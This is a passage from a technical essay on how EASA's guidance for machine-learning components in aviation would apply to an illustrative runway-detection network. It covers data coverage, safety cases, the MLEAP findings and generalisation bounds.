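In ordinary software, teams judge whether they have tested enough partly by measuring how much of the code the tests ran. For a learned component, EASA has the team evaluate performance across all pairs of ODD parameters instead. Suppose the team describes the runway finder's ODD with eight parameters and divides each into five bands. There are 28 pairs of parameters and 25 combinations of bands for each pair, so the tests need to cover 700 combinations. Covering every combination of all eight parameters would mean 390,625. Each approach tests one combination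 for every pair, so a set of 400 approaches could cover all 700 pairwise combinations, but it could cover at most 400 of the 390,625.

Testing pairs of conditions would catch a network that fails when the sun is low and the runway is wet, but could miss one that fails only when the paint is also worn. The method also depends on the team thinking of the right parameters, because they can't check coverage of a condition they haven't listed.

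The team then integrates the constituent with the rest of the system and verifies each of the constituent's requirements by conventional methods (DA-10). Throughout the process, the team keeps the data sets and the tools that altered them under the same version control as the code (CM-01), so an investigator can later establish exactly which images were used to produce the network used in flight.

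All this assumes that the team trained the network itself. If it buys a finished model, it can't choose the training method, so LM-02 no longer applies. For several other objectives, the team can rely on the supplier's documents if they are good enough, but otherwise must do the work itself. It must still build its own test set. EASA also asks the team to identify any functions of the purchased model that it doesn't need and prepare to deactivate them (RU-03). Deactivation is a familiar idea for a software library with separate routines, but it is hard to see what it would involve for a network in which every function shares the same weights.

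### The other building blocks

Learning assurance is part of a larger EASA framework with four building blocks. Every project must complete all of the first block, trustworthiness analysis, in which the company describes the system and its users, then assesses safety, security and ethics. The ethics assessment also matters for safety because it covers the risk that people lose skills they no longer practise (ET-08). The runway finder's safety case assumes that pilots follow misleading guidance at most 1 time in 100. After a few years of good guidance, that rate could rise even if the network doesn't change.

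The AI assurance block includes learning assurance, explanations for engineers and accident investigators, and the recording of data in service. The human factors block covers what the pilot sees and understands, and how people and the system share the work. EASA includes the last block, safety risk mitigation, because it accepts that a company may not always understand a model's inner workings well enough to meet every objective in the other blocks, and may then have to reduce the remaining risk by other means.

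How thoroughly a company must address these last three blocks depends partly on the assurance level and partly on how much authority people give the system. EASA grades that authority in AI levels, which don't depend on how severe a failure would be. EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, lists a Level 0 that Issue 2 didn't have.

| AI level | What the system does | What the person does |
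|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with the system |
| 1A | Adds to what the person can perceive | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Carries out tasks fixed in advance, to help with the person's goal | Oversees and can override |
| 2B | Works towards a shared goal, with tasks changing hands along the way | Oversees and can override |
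| 3A | Decides and acts | Stands by as a safeguard |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Has no supervising role |

The runway finder is at Level 1, because the pilot makes the decisions and flies the aircraft. Connecting it to an autopilot would probably move it to Level 2. A system at a low AI level can still cause harm, since a display that only gives advice can lead a pilot towards a taxiway instead of the runway.

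### What EASA would accept first

Issue 2 covers Levels 1 and 2 only, and EASA limits how critical the first systems can be. For supervised learning, it will initially accept aircraft applications only if no item in the AI/ML constituent needs assurance level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it will accept only level D. Similar limits apply to air traffic systems. EASA set these limits because it has little operational experience with the guidance and doesn't yet know how companies can meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. Generalisation bounds are particularly difficult for unsupervised learning.

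The illustrative runway finder is a level B system, so EASA wouldn't accept it at first. In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes develop an item to a lower level because an independent part backs it up, but EASA doesn't allow this inside an AI/ML constituent. The team therefore couldn't call the network level C on the grounds that the monitor and the pilot would catch its mistakes. It would have to restrict the runway finder's use until the worst failure was no more than Major, or perhaps start with small aircraft, which have looser targets.

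The state of the evidence seems to justify these cautious limits. EASA expects to take many of the missing means of compliance from ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard that European and American committees are writing together. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-related systems, gives the planned publication date as the end of 2026.

EASA published Proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026. In its announcement, EASA (2026) says that the draft extends the scope to Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft renames the AI/ML constituent the "AI constituent" and allows off-the-shelf models, including large language models, under strict limits on criticality.

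The essay also describes a proposal to let EASA lower the required assurance level by one step if a company shows that its system makes flying safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a set floor, and a special EASA board would decide each case. The argument for the proposal is that certification has traditionally counted only the harm from a system's failures, so a regulator could refuse a device that would save more people than its failures would kill. The argument against it is that a lower level means less rigorous evidence, and a company needs good evidence to show that the benefit is real. For the runway finder, the reduction would mean level C instead of level B. If EASA keeps its present limit, it would consider the system at level C but turn it away at level B.

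## Does EASA ask for a safety case?

EASA asks an aircraft company to meet a list of objectives and carry out a safety assessment, not to write a safety case. Its definition of learning assurance contains neither the term "safety case" nor a claim that the system is safe, although people sometimes describe learning assurance as a method built around a safety case. Air traffic control is different, because European law already requires a written argument for changes there. How much the lack of such a requirement matters for aircraft depends on how close a company would be to having a safety case after doing everything on EASA's list.

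### What EASA's documents contain

The term "safety case" appears only once in Issue 2's chapter on safety assessment, where a reader would most expect it. In a passage on models that estimate the uncertainty of their own outputs, EASA notes that monitoring functions could use those estimates and so "contribute to the safety case". It doesn't explain the term or list a safety case among the things a company should produce. The sentence follows a paragraph on air traffic management, where the term is common, which may explain why EASA used it. The chapter doesn't use the term "assurance case".

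*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that neither EASA's previous guidance on machine learning nor its AI roadmap explicitly mentioned assurance cases. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first rules on AI. Its summary describes the proposal as a set of "detailed specifications" on trustworthiness and doesn't mention safety cases.

### What the safety assessment already does

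Aircraft companies had to carry out safety assessments long before machine learning, and EASA has kept the principles unchanged. A company can't skip the assessment. The safety risk mitigation block can make up for gaps in learning assurance, but not for gaps in the safety assessment.

Unlike ordinary software, a learned component needs a failure rate of its own, and EASA suggests a way to estimate one.

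For the runway finder, the team would first list the ways the network can fail, such as misplacing the runway for most of an approach. It would then choose an error measure that matches the hazard, counting misleading approaches instead of wrong images. Suppose 0.2% of the approaches in the development data are misleading, and the generalisation bound allows the rate on new approaches to be up to 0.5 percentage points higher. The team then has to assume a rate of 0.7% in the safety assessment, which is within the 1 in 100 that the runway finder's safety case allows. If the bound were 2 percentage points, the assumed rate would be 2.2%, and the team would have to constrain the training to get a tighter bound or change the system's design. In either case, the team also looks for parts of the ODD where errors cluster and writes safety requirements to deal with them.

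EASA points out that these error rates are averages, so an average of 0.7% could hide a much higher rate when the sun is low. It also says that connecting probability in machine learning with safety analysis is still difficult.

The assessment also covers the step that failed in the runway finder's safety case, where the team multiplied the failure rates of three protections as if they were independent. EASA expects companies to state and validate their assumptions. If a design duplicates items to improve reliability, EASA also expects companies to take particular care to confirm the benefit, for example by checking that the items' errors are uncorrelated. A team that did this might well discover that glare makes both the network and the monitor fail. It could still miss that glare also dazzles the pilot, because this advice is about equipment.

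### Is the argument already there?

A company that had done all this could draw much of a safety case from its existing documents:

- Goal: Each failure condition of the runway finder meets its target.
  - Goal: The network fails no more often than the safety assessment assumes.
    - Solution: Test results, with a margin for generalisation.
  - Goal: The team has found and corrected errors in the learning process.
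    - Solution: Records showing that the team met every objective.

The weakest step is the last, where someone has to explain why meeting these particular objectives gives enough confidence that the errors are gone. Toulmin calls this explanation the warrant.

For ordinary software, regulators supply the warrant by accepting a standard. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes how this works for large aeroplanes. The certification specifications lead to industry standards for developing systems and assessing their safety, and then to detailed standards for software, hardware and environmental tests. A company that writes level B software can tell the authority that it will follow DO-178C, the current software standard, and later show that it did. It doesn't have to argue that DO-178C is a good standard, because the authorities have already accepted it.

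On this view, a separate safety case for a learned component would mostly repeat work that the company has done elsewhere. Leaving the argument in the standard also has advantages, because every applicant has to meet the same requirements and a company can't make up for thin evidence by writing well.

No regulator has yet accepted a standard for learned components in this way, and EASA says its own anticipated means of compliance are neither definitive nor detailed.

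EASA's treatment of uncertainty shows what is missing. It separates aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in the data, such as camera noise, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. If the training images include too few wet runways, or the ODD omits worn paint, the uncertainty is epistemic. The company has to assess how aleatory uncertainty affects the whole system. For epistemic uncertainty, the safety assessment relies on the learning assurance objectives. Meeting those objectives may be enough, but that is a very large assumption, since the team may not have listed every condition that matters.

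Engineers can also disagree about what would satisfy an objective. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone isn't enough, since no finite set of tests can establish correct behaviour on every possible input. This is compatible with EASA's suggestion of deriving generalisation bounds from a large test set, if testing is used to establish average performance and other methods cover rare failures. But someone has to explain what each piece of evidence is meant to show about the particular system, and a table of completed objectives doesn't include that explanation.

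Some of this reasoning will probably appear in exchanges between the company and EASA. Until there are formal rules, EASA can apply parts of the concept paper to an aircraft project through a Certification Review Item, a document used to settle a certification issue. A careful exchange could contain most of a good safety argument, but outsiders would rarely be able to check it, and the next applicant might have to start again.

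Vidot and colleagues suggest using assurance cases to build, share and discuss the arguments that support a demonstration of conformity. The safety case would then accompany the objectives instead of replacing them, which seems the most sensible arrangement. The company can cite an accepted method where one exists, and should otherwise write down why its evidence is enough.

EASA's recent advice to other authorities leans towards safety cases, though it doesn't use the term. In its 2026 paper for Asia and the Pacific, EASA suggests that regulators ask a company, "How is the evidence linked to the safety assessment?" It also says that the themes of its framework are most useful together, "rather than as separate checklists". An explicit argument could answer that question where another test report wouldn't, but reviewing one takes skill, and the same paper raises the question of what expertise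 and access an authority needs.

### Air traffic management comes closer

Suppose an air traffic control centre wants to add a learned tool that predicts how fast aircraft will climb and descend, similar to one of EASA's own examples. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, the centre has to assess the change to its whole "functional system", which includes the controllers and their procedures as well as the equipment. An accurate tool could still be unsafe if controllers relied on it in weather it wasn't built for.

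The regulation also requires the centre to give this assurance as "a complete, documented and valid argument" that its safety criteria are right, and that the changed system will meet them and continue to meet them. This is very close to the definition of a safety case, and air traffic engineers often call the argument one.

Organisations that supply other services, such as radar surveillance data, carry out a safety support assessment instead. They can't show on their own that the overall operation is safe, because they don't decide how controllers use the data. In EASA's summary, the assessment has to demonstrate that the changed system will behave as specified, and "only as specified in the specified context". The control centre can then use that narrower claim in its own argument. For example, a radar supplier might claim that its aircraft positions are accurate to a stated distance within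 a stated area, and the centre would argue that this is accurate enough for the way it separates aircraft.

Both kinds of assessment have to include criteria for monitoring the system after the change. Aircraft manufacturers also have to collect and investigate reports of problems in service but, unlike them, an air traffic provider has to include a claim about the future in its argument and name the measurements that would show whether the claim still holds.

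Regulations adopted in 2023 made the contrast with aircraft less sharp. They added a separate system for certifying air traffic equipment or declaring its conformity, which is closer to how aircraft parts are approved. But the provider still has to argue that the change as a whole is safe.

One likely reason for the difference is that every control centre has its own airspace, staff and procedures, so a standard can't settle as much in advance as it can for an aircraft type, which is the same product wherever it flies. Learned components are products too, but their safety depends heavily on local conditions, as a control centre's does. For example, a network trained on European runways may do badly on others.

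### The rules in progress

EASA published the first of two proposals for AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or work with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026), public comments closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. The second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the two proposals as stages of a single plan.

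The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets out requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law so that the EU must take those requirements into account when it makes future aviation rules on AI. EASA's job is to turn the requirements into specifications that suit aviation.

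This origin probably makes an explicit safety case less likely, because the Act's requirements are a list and the natural response is another list. But Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, describes the proposed requirements as independent of any particular technology. Such requirements can't specify how to test a neural network, so the detail has to come from elsewhere. If an industry standard doesn't supply it, each company will have to justify its own method with an argument.

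EASA has been developing the concept paper separately. Proposed Issue 3 was open for comment until 12 August 2026. EASA calls it the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. Like Issue 2, it isn't binding.

### The standard everyone is waiting for

The missing industry standard is ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE, which develops aviation standards in Europe, and SAE International in the United States are writing it together, which is why it has two numbers. Their joint committee began work in 2019, with members from industry, regulators and universities. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard to set out industrial best practice for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

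*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) outlines the development workflow in a draft standard. The workflow runs from the operating conditions of the whole system to a model on the target hardware. Its steps largely match EASA's W-shaped process, and a company could use the standard as a means of compliance. The outline has no separate step for writing a safety argument.

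Publication of the standard has slipped repeatedly. In 2024 it was expected in the second quarter of 2025. The committee released a draft for comment in August 2025, and that month SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation at a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) meeting, gave a target of June 2026. The committee missed that date too, and its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026.

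The standard's scope seems to have narrowed. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced a draft "process standard" for products "implementing AI". The title on the committee's page is now "Development and Assurance considerations for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment implemented with Machine Learning". A separate report on reinforcement learning is planned for mid-2027.

Once regulators accept ED-324, companies will be able to cite it much as they now cite DO-178C, and will be under less pressure to write an explicit argument. Whether that is good depends on how well the committee can justify its choices. EUROCAE also plans a volume of supporting information, which might give some of the reasons. Its target date is 30 June 2027, six months after the standard's, so early users may have the objectives before the explanation.

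### Other regulators, and the car industry

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) inherited much of the European system, including Regulation 2017/373. British air traffic providers therefore still have to make a documented argument, and the CAA has published guidance on writing safety cases for air traffic services and aerodromes. But it certifies aircraft against specifications, much as EASA does. Although Britain has a long tradition of safety cases, a British company with a learned landing system would face roughly the same gap as a European one.

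The FAA also relies on regulations and accepted standards, including DO-178C. In its 2024 roadmap for AI, it proposes to introduce the technology gradually within that system. The difficulty is the same as in Europe. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Some American researchers would go further than the FAA has. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone* quotes a report from NASA, which does research on aviation safety but doesn't certify airliners. The report calls an assurance case "the most suitable method to formalize the arguments and evidence" for increasingly autonomous systems.

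Car makers have three standards that call for an explicit argument. ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics in road vehicles, requires a safety case. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI in vehicles and calls for an assurance argument about the AI system. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, is built around the safety case. It lists topics the case must address and lets the developer choose the technology and the measures for checking the case in service.

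| Regulator or standard | What it covers | Does it require an explicit safety argument? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA | Aircraft | No, but it requires a safety assessment |
| EASA | Air traffic services | Yes, for changes to the functional system |
| UK CAA | Aircraft | No, as at EASA |
| UK CAA | Air traffic services | Yes, under the inherited regulation |
| FAA | Aircraft | No, but it requires a safety assessment |
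| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in vehicle electronics | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Yes |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Yes |

ISO 26262 is the most useful comparison for EASA because it grades rigour by risk and prescribes a detailed development process, much as aviation standards do, but also requires a safety case. Requiring both doesn't guarantee a good argument, because a hurried team can fill the safety case with documents that the process produced anyway.

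A written argument is also worth less if it doesn't have to convince anyone outside the company. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles, and no federal regulator has to accept a safety case before a new model goes on sale. An aircraft company may never write its argument down in one place, but it can't sell the aircraft until the authority has examined the evidence and approved the design.

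## What must the evidence about data show?

Under its requirements, the runway finder's network must find the four corners of a runway, but the marked images determine what counts as a corner. So a mistake in the data can do the same damage as a mistake in a requirement. For example, some runways have a displaced threshold, a painted line that can be hundreds of metres beyond the start of the pavement, and aircraft must not land before it. If the people marking the images always mark the start of the pavement instead, the network learns to do the same and guides pilots to land short. It also scores well in testing, because the test images have the same mistake.

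### Requirements for the data

The team therefore has to write requirements for the data and review them like any others. Some come from the ODD. If it includes wet runways, the data must too. Others come from the hazards. Mistaking a taxiway for the runway is dangerous, so the team needs many approaches to airports where a taxiway runs beside the runway. The performance requirement also determines how accurate the marks must be. If the network may misplace a corner by four pixels, the marks have to be more accurate than that, or the test will partly measure errors in the marks.

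EASA builds on an existing standard for aeronautical data such as charts and navigation databases. The company specifies the accuracy, origin and resolution of each type of data, and how to protect it from corruption. It also has to say how confident it is that the data will still apply when the system is in use, since airports repaint runways and replace lights. EASA expects stricter requirements at higher assurance levels. For a low-criticality system, it might accept some overlap between the training and test sets.

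| Property | What the team has to show | A possible test | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data suit the intended use | Compare the cameras and runways with those in service | The training images come from a different camera |
| Completeness | The data include all the conditions in the ODD | Count the examples in each combination of conditions | No approach has both a wet runway and low sun |
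| Representativeness | Conditions appear about as often as they will in service | Compare the frequencies statistically | Most of the flights took place in summer |
| Balance | No important case is too rare for the network to learn | Count the examples and errors for each case | Only 1% of the images show a parallel taxiway |
| Label accuracy | The marked answers are right | Have a second person mark a sample | Markers ignore displaced thresholds |
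| Traceability | The team can trace each image to its source and repeat every change to it | Rebuild part of the data set from the original recordings | Nobody knows which images someone sharpened |
| Independence | The test set gives the network no unfair help | Search for shared flights and near-identical images | Frames from one landing are in both sets |

EASA has no separate entry for balance in its list of data requirements, but deals with imbalances when it discusses completeness and representativeness.

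### How the tests work

Representativeness is easiest to test for something the team can measure. Suppose 10% of landings in service will be on wet runways. A set of 400 approaches should then include about 40 of them, but the team has only 12. A chi-square test takes the gap between each actual and expected count, squares it, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

(12 − 40)²/40 + (388 − 360)²/360 ≈ 21.8

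Chance alone would give a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the data clearly have too few wet runways.

A data set can pass this test on every parameter and still be unrepresentative. For example, wet runways and low sun might each appear as often as they should, but never together. Some features are also hard to express as parameters, and EASA says it is impossible to codify every background an image might have. One method it describes for such cases is a "distribution discriminator", a function that estimates how likely a data set is to have come from the intended conditions. The team can check the discriminator without labels, using data from inside and outside those conditions. But the team has to think of the outside examples, so a discriminator that rejects snow and night landings might still accept a difference that nobody thought to test.

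*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) gives a worked example of checking labels on photographs of traffic signs. A technique called confident learning uses a model's predictions to find labels that are probably wrong, and people then check those labels and correct them where necessary. This check is part of a small assurance case about test data, which also has to show that the developers haven't used the data and that the data represent the intended use. The researchers keep the case, along with the versions of the data and model, in the kind of notebook data scientists use every day, so an outside assessor can repeat the check.

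Some wrong labels will remain, and the team should estimate how many. Suppose somebody rechecks a random 1,000 of the runway finder's 20,000 test images and finds 3 wrong labels, which suggests about 60 in the whole set. The network appeared to get 100 images wrong, so wrong labels might explain more than half of those apparent mistakes. Wrong labels can also hide real mistakes, as with the displaced thresholds. Confident learning probably wouldn't find those labels, because the model learned the same wrong rule that the markers followed.

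### Writing down the conditions

Most of these tests compare the data with the ODD, so they are only as good as the ODD. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, researchers at the German Aerospace Center adapt a table from a car-industry standard. Each row gives an attribute, such as an aircraft's speed, with its range and whether the ODD includes or excludes it. The rows come under three headings: scenery (things that stay put), environment (mostly weather and communications) and dynamic elements (things that move). For a learned component, the researchers add a fourth heading for effects from the rest of the system, such as sensor error. They also add columns for the distribution of each attribute's values and the sensor that supplies them.

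The team starts from the conditions for the whole system and keeps those that matter to the component. It then rewrites them in terms of what the component receives, adds the characteristics of the sensors and looks for anything missing. Finally, experts review the result.

One part of PYCASX, an example collision-avoidance system, gives only vertical advice, such as to climb. The full system works at altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, but for vertical advice only the height difference between the two aircraft matters. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, so together they can close a gap of 10,000 feet in the 60 seconds that the ODD covers. The ODD therefore includes height differences of up to 10,000 feet in either direction, and the data must cover that range.

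The search for missing conditions identified the pilot's reaction time. The researchers set it to zero, as earlier studies had, and also assumed that GPS has no error. Real pilots don't react instantly, so a reviewer should object to the zero reaction time, but the reviewer can find this assumption because it has its own row in the table.

The researchers count 16 attributes for the part that gives horizontal advice. MLEAP, an EASA research project, had described the conditions for a similar system with only six: the time until the aircraft get too close, the distance between them, their speeds, the direction of the other aircraft and its heading. The shorter list omits the type of aircraft, so a team could include helicopters in its data without noticing that this was a choice. It also omits how quickly an aircraft can turn, which can change the best advice.

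EASA expects the ranges of some attributes to depend on other attributes, but the table can't express this. Suppose the runway finder's team requires visibility of at least 5 km at midday and at least 8 km when the sun is low. The table would have to include all visibilities from 5 km upwards and all sun positions, so it would wrongly include 5 km with a low sun.

The distribution column is a bigger problem. The researchers fill it in only for attributes that never vary, because they expect the other distributions to depend on the data a team collects. But if a team copies the distribution from its own data, those data will always look representative. The expected distribution has to come from another source, such as flight records or weather statistics.

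### Counting combinations

Once the team has a written ODD, it can measure how much of it the data cover. One method EASA suggests is to divide each parameter's range into bands and count the examples in each combination of bands. If each of MLEAP's six parameters has four bands, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 full combinations. Taken two at a time, the parameters form 15 pairs with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations each, for a total of only 15 × 16 = 240.

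Each encounter between two aircraft covers 15 of the 240 pairs. The team needs at least 16 encounters to cover them all, and about 20 well-chosen ones are enough. Those 20 are less than 0.5% of the full combinations. The difference between the number of pairs and the number of full combinations grows quickly as parameters are added. Sixteen parameters with four bands each have about 4.3 billion full combinations but only 1,920 pairs of values.

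As with the runway finder, good results on every pair are some evidence against faults caused by one or two conditions, but much weaker evidence against faults that need three. The six parameters have 1,280 triples of values, and 20 encounters can cover at most 400 of them. Faults that need three conditions matter for collision avoidance because whether two aircraft will collide depends on their distance, speeds and directions together. Networks of this kind approximate large lookup tables, so engineers can generate as many examples as they like and cover all 4,096 combinations. The runway finder's team can't do this so easily, because it needs a flight or a realistic simulation for every approach.

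Pairwise coverage also doesn't establish a failure rate. A single example is enough to cover a pair, and one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. Conditions can differ within a band too, since the same band may include visibility of 5 km and 9 km. Some combinations are empty because they can't occur. The sun is never low at noon in midsummer, for example, so the team should record that combination as impossible rather than as a gap in the data.

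### Rare conditions need extra data

A data set that includes every combination equally often is complete, but it doesn't represent normal flying. Suppose the sun is low on 1% of approaches, and the network gives misleading guidance on 10% of those. A representative set of 400 approaches would include about 4 with low sun. The network would have about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of handling all 4 correctly, so the team would probably miss the problem.

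The team therefore collects 100 approaches with low sun and 300 without. The network misleads on 10 of the first group and none of the second. That is 10 in 400, or 2.5%, which is over the limit of 1 in 100 in the runway finder's safety case. But low sun accounts for a quarter of the test set and only 1% of real landings. Weighting each group by its real share gives a very different answer:

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.1%

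This is the better estimate of the average, as long as the 1% is right. At an airport where pilots often land towards the setting sun, the share might be 15%, and the rate would then be 1.5%. The team should also report the 10% separately, because glare affects the pilot too.

EASA wants companies to consider both completeness and representativeness in all three data sets. For testing, the team can do this by recording the conditions of each approach and weighting the results. Training is harder, because the mix of images affects what the network learns. If a quarter of the training images have low sun, the network may get better at handling glare and slightly worse in ordinary light. The team could detect this by weighting the test results, but the weighting wouldn't fix it.

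### What MLEAP found

EASA set up MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) to find practical ways of meeting its objectives. According to EASA's (2024) slides for industry, the project ran for two years from May 2022 with about €1.5 million in EU funding. The partners were Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The project's three tasks covered data, generalisation and robustness.

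The partners worked on three aviation systems. One turns air traffic controllers' speech into text, with a target of getting no more than 10% of words wrong. Another is meant to detect 95% of the dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. The third is a collision-avoidance system for drones.

The speech system must handle French and Chinese accents. Airbus's own 150 hours of recordings included both. None of the other four collections on EASA's slides included Chinese accents, so a team that relied only on those would have had no data for a required accent, however many hours it used.

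The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) draws on more than 80 earlier works and identifies more than 15 factors that affect the completeness and representativeness of data. The partners tested methods on small, familiar data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on the aviation systems. Few tools measure the two properties directly, so the partners adapted more general measures, such as how similar the samples are to each other. None of the methods could isolate the effect of even a few factors, and all of them needed an expert to interpret the results. The methods gave useful information about images and tables of numbers, but the attempt on speech produced nothing helpful.

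Principal component analysis reduces data with many dimensions to a two-dimensional plot, where an empty patch may mean that some conditions are missing. An expert still has to work out which conditions the patch represents and whether they could occur in real life.

According to the MLEAP Consortium, nobody can objectively measure how complete or representative a dataset is without knowing the full range of real conditions and how often each occurs. Engineers know the full range for a lookup table, but not for photographs of runways. The consortium also concluded that developers must trade off representing normal conditions against covering rare ones. It tried two ways to compensate for unbalanced collision-avoidance data, and neither clearly improved generalisation.

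These results suggest that reporting a score is not enough to meet EASA's data objectives. Under EASA's guidance, companies must now assess completeness case by case, using several methods and usually a lot of expert judgement, which makes the written argument more important.

### Conditions that nobody listed

The strongest objection is that nobody can list every condition that matters. A team could fill all 4,096 combinations, match every expected distribution and still miss a seventh parameter. The German Aerospace Center's format makes such an omission easy to overlook because it treats any attribute missing from the table as irrelevant, so a reader can't tell whether the author ruled it out or never thought of it.

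Requirements for ordinary software are often incomplete too, but the programmer knows which features of an image the code uses. In a neural network, training determines those features, and the German researchers accept that developers often can't tell which patterns in the data matter most.

One response is to search harder for attributes missing from the list. The German framework recommends following the signal on its way to the sensor. For the runway finder, light travels from the sun to the runway, then through the air and the glass in front of the camera. Asking what could go wrong at each step might lead the team to add insects on the glass. The researchers also say that teams must validate the assumption that unlisted attributes don't matter. The runway finder's team could record a few attributes it thinks are irrelevant, such as the colour of the surrounding fields, and check whether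 the error rate varies with them. These steps help, but they can't show that the list is complete.

Random sampling doesn't require a list of conditions. If the team tests the network on a random selection of real landings, unlisted conditions will turn up about as often as they do in service, and the average error will reflect them. So at least part of the test set should be a plain random sample, even if the team chooses the rest to fill gaps in the table. The sample will still miss most very rare conditions. And before the system enters service, the team can only sample landings by similar aircraft, probably at airports that were willing to help.

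The team can also use the network's errors to find a missing parameter. If most errors happen at a few airports, the team can look for what those airports have in common, and might discover that it is sunlight reflecting off the sea. The MLEAP Consortium recommends using the trained model in this way, alongside the ODD, to improve the data. This works only if the data already includes examples of the condition.

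The objection rules out any claim that the data cover every relevant condition. The team can still claim that it searched carefully, that a random sample of landings revealed no large problem, and that the monitor and the pilot can deal with any remaining problems. The last claim is the weakest, because a condition that nobody thought of is probably also missing from the tests of the monitor and the pilot.

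## What must the evidence about the model show?

Good data don't guarantee a good network, so the safety case also needs evidence about the model. Two teams could train the same kind of network on the same images and get different results, because training starts from random weights and usually uses the images in random order. Some evidence about the model, such as the training record, describes how the team made the network and gives a reason to believe the team would have noticed its own mistakes. Other evidence, such as how the network responds to a blurred image, describes the finished network and is directly relevant to what it will do in flight.

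### How the team made the network

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which contains the learning assurance objectives, asks the company to describe the network's architecture, meaning the type and arrangement of its layers (LM-01). The paper allows a simpler model with a slightly higher error if that model still meets its requirements, because simple models are easier to train and explain and may generalise better.

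To check for bias and variance, the runway finder's team could divide its training approaches into five parts and train five networks, each with a different part left out. If each network gives misleading output on about 3% of the approaches left out of its training, the design is probably too simple (bias). If the rates range from 0.1% to 3%, the result depends heavily on the choice of training approaches (variance). The team should also change a few labels and the random starting weights, and check that the results stay about the same (LM-11).

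For the network the team finally selects, EASA suggests weaker measures. It defines bias as the average error on the training data and variance as the statistical variance of that error (LM-08). If these definitions are taken literally, a network that had memorised its training images would score zero on both, so performance on the approaches left out of training is better evidence.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe a real runway detector much like the illustrative one. For each training run, they recommend keeping the data, the code and hardware details, the starting weights, the random seeds and the logs, so that someone else can repeat the run. They trained their detector for up to 90,000 steps and kept the version from around step 50,000, where validation error was lowest.

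Some argue that certification needs only the test set and whatever it takes to rebuild the network, such as its architecture and weights, and that keeping other records is good internal practice. This is reasonable for any claim that tests can settle, since a network that passes a good enough test is equally safe however the team made it. But the team also has to show that no test image got into the training set, and it can't do that without a record of the training images.

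### Generalisation bounds

LM-04 asks for a guaranteed limit on the gap between a network's error in development and its error in service. The simplest guarantee of this kind applies when training chooses from a finite number of possible networks:

gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

H is the set of networks that training could produce, and |H| is its size. The number of training examples is n, and ln is the natural logarithm. The gap is the true error rate minus the error rate on the training examples. The bound can fail if the team draws examples that make a network look much more accurate than it is, and δ is the highest probability of this that the team will accept. The examples must be independent and come from the same conditions as the flights.

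For one network, fixed before anyone collects the data, the probability that the gap exceeds ε is at most e^(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. But training searches H for a network that does well on these particular examples, so the guarantee has to hold for every network in H at once. The probability that the gap exceeds ε for at least one of them is at most |H| × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

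Suppose a network has one million parameters of 32 bits each, and the team has one million training examples. The parameters can take 2^32,000,000 different settings, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. If δ is 1%, ln(1/δ) is only 4.6, which makes no visible difference. The bound is then

√(22.2 million / 2 million) ≈ 3.3

An error rate is always between 0 and 1, so a guarantee that the gap is at most 3.3 is useless, or "vacuous" as researchers call it. The runway finder's safety assessment assumed a bound of half a percentage point, and the team would need about 440 billion independent examples to reach it.

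The network may still generalise well. The bound is so large because it allows for every possible setting of the weights, including settings that training would never reach. Compression can tighten it. If the team can describe the network in 2,000 bits, using a code chosen in advance, ln|H| falls to about 1,400 and the bound to 2.6 percentage points. If the team fixes the network before looking at the examples, as with a held-out test set, |H| is 1 and a million examples give a bound of 0.15 percentage points.

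### What the newest bounds achieve

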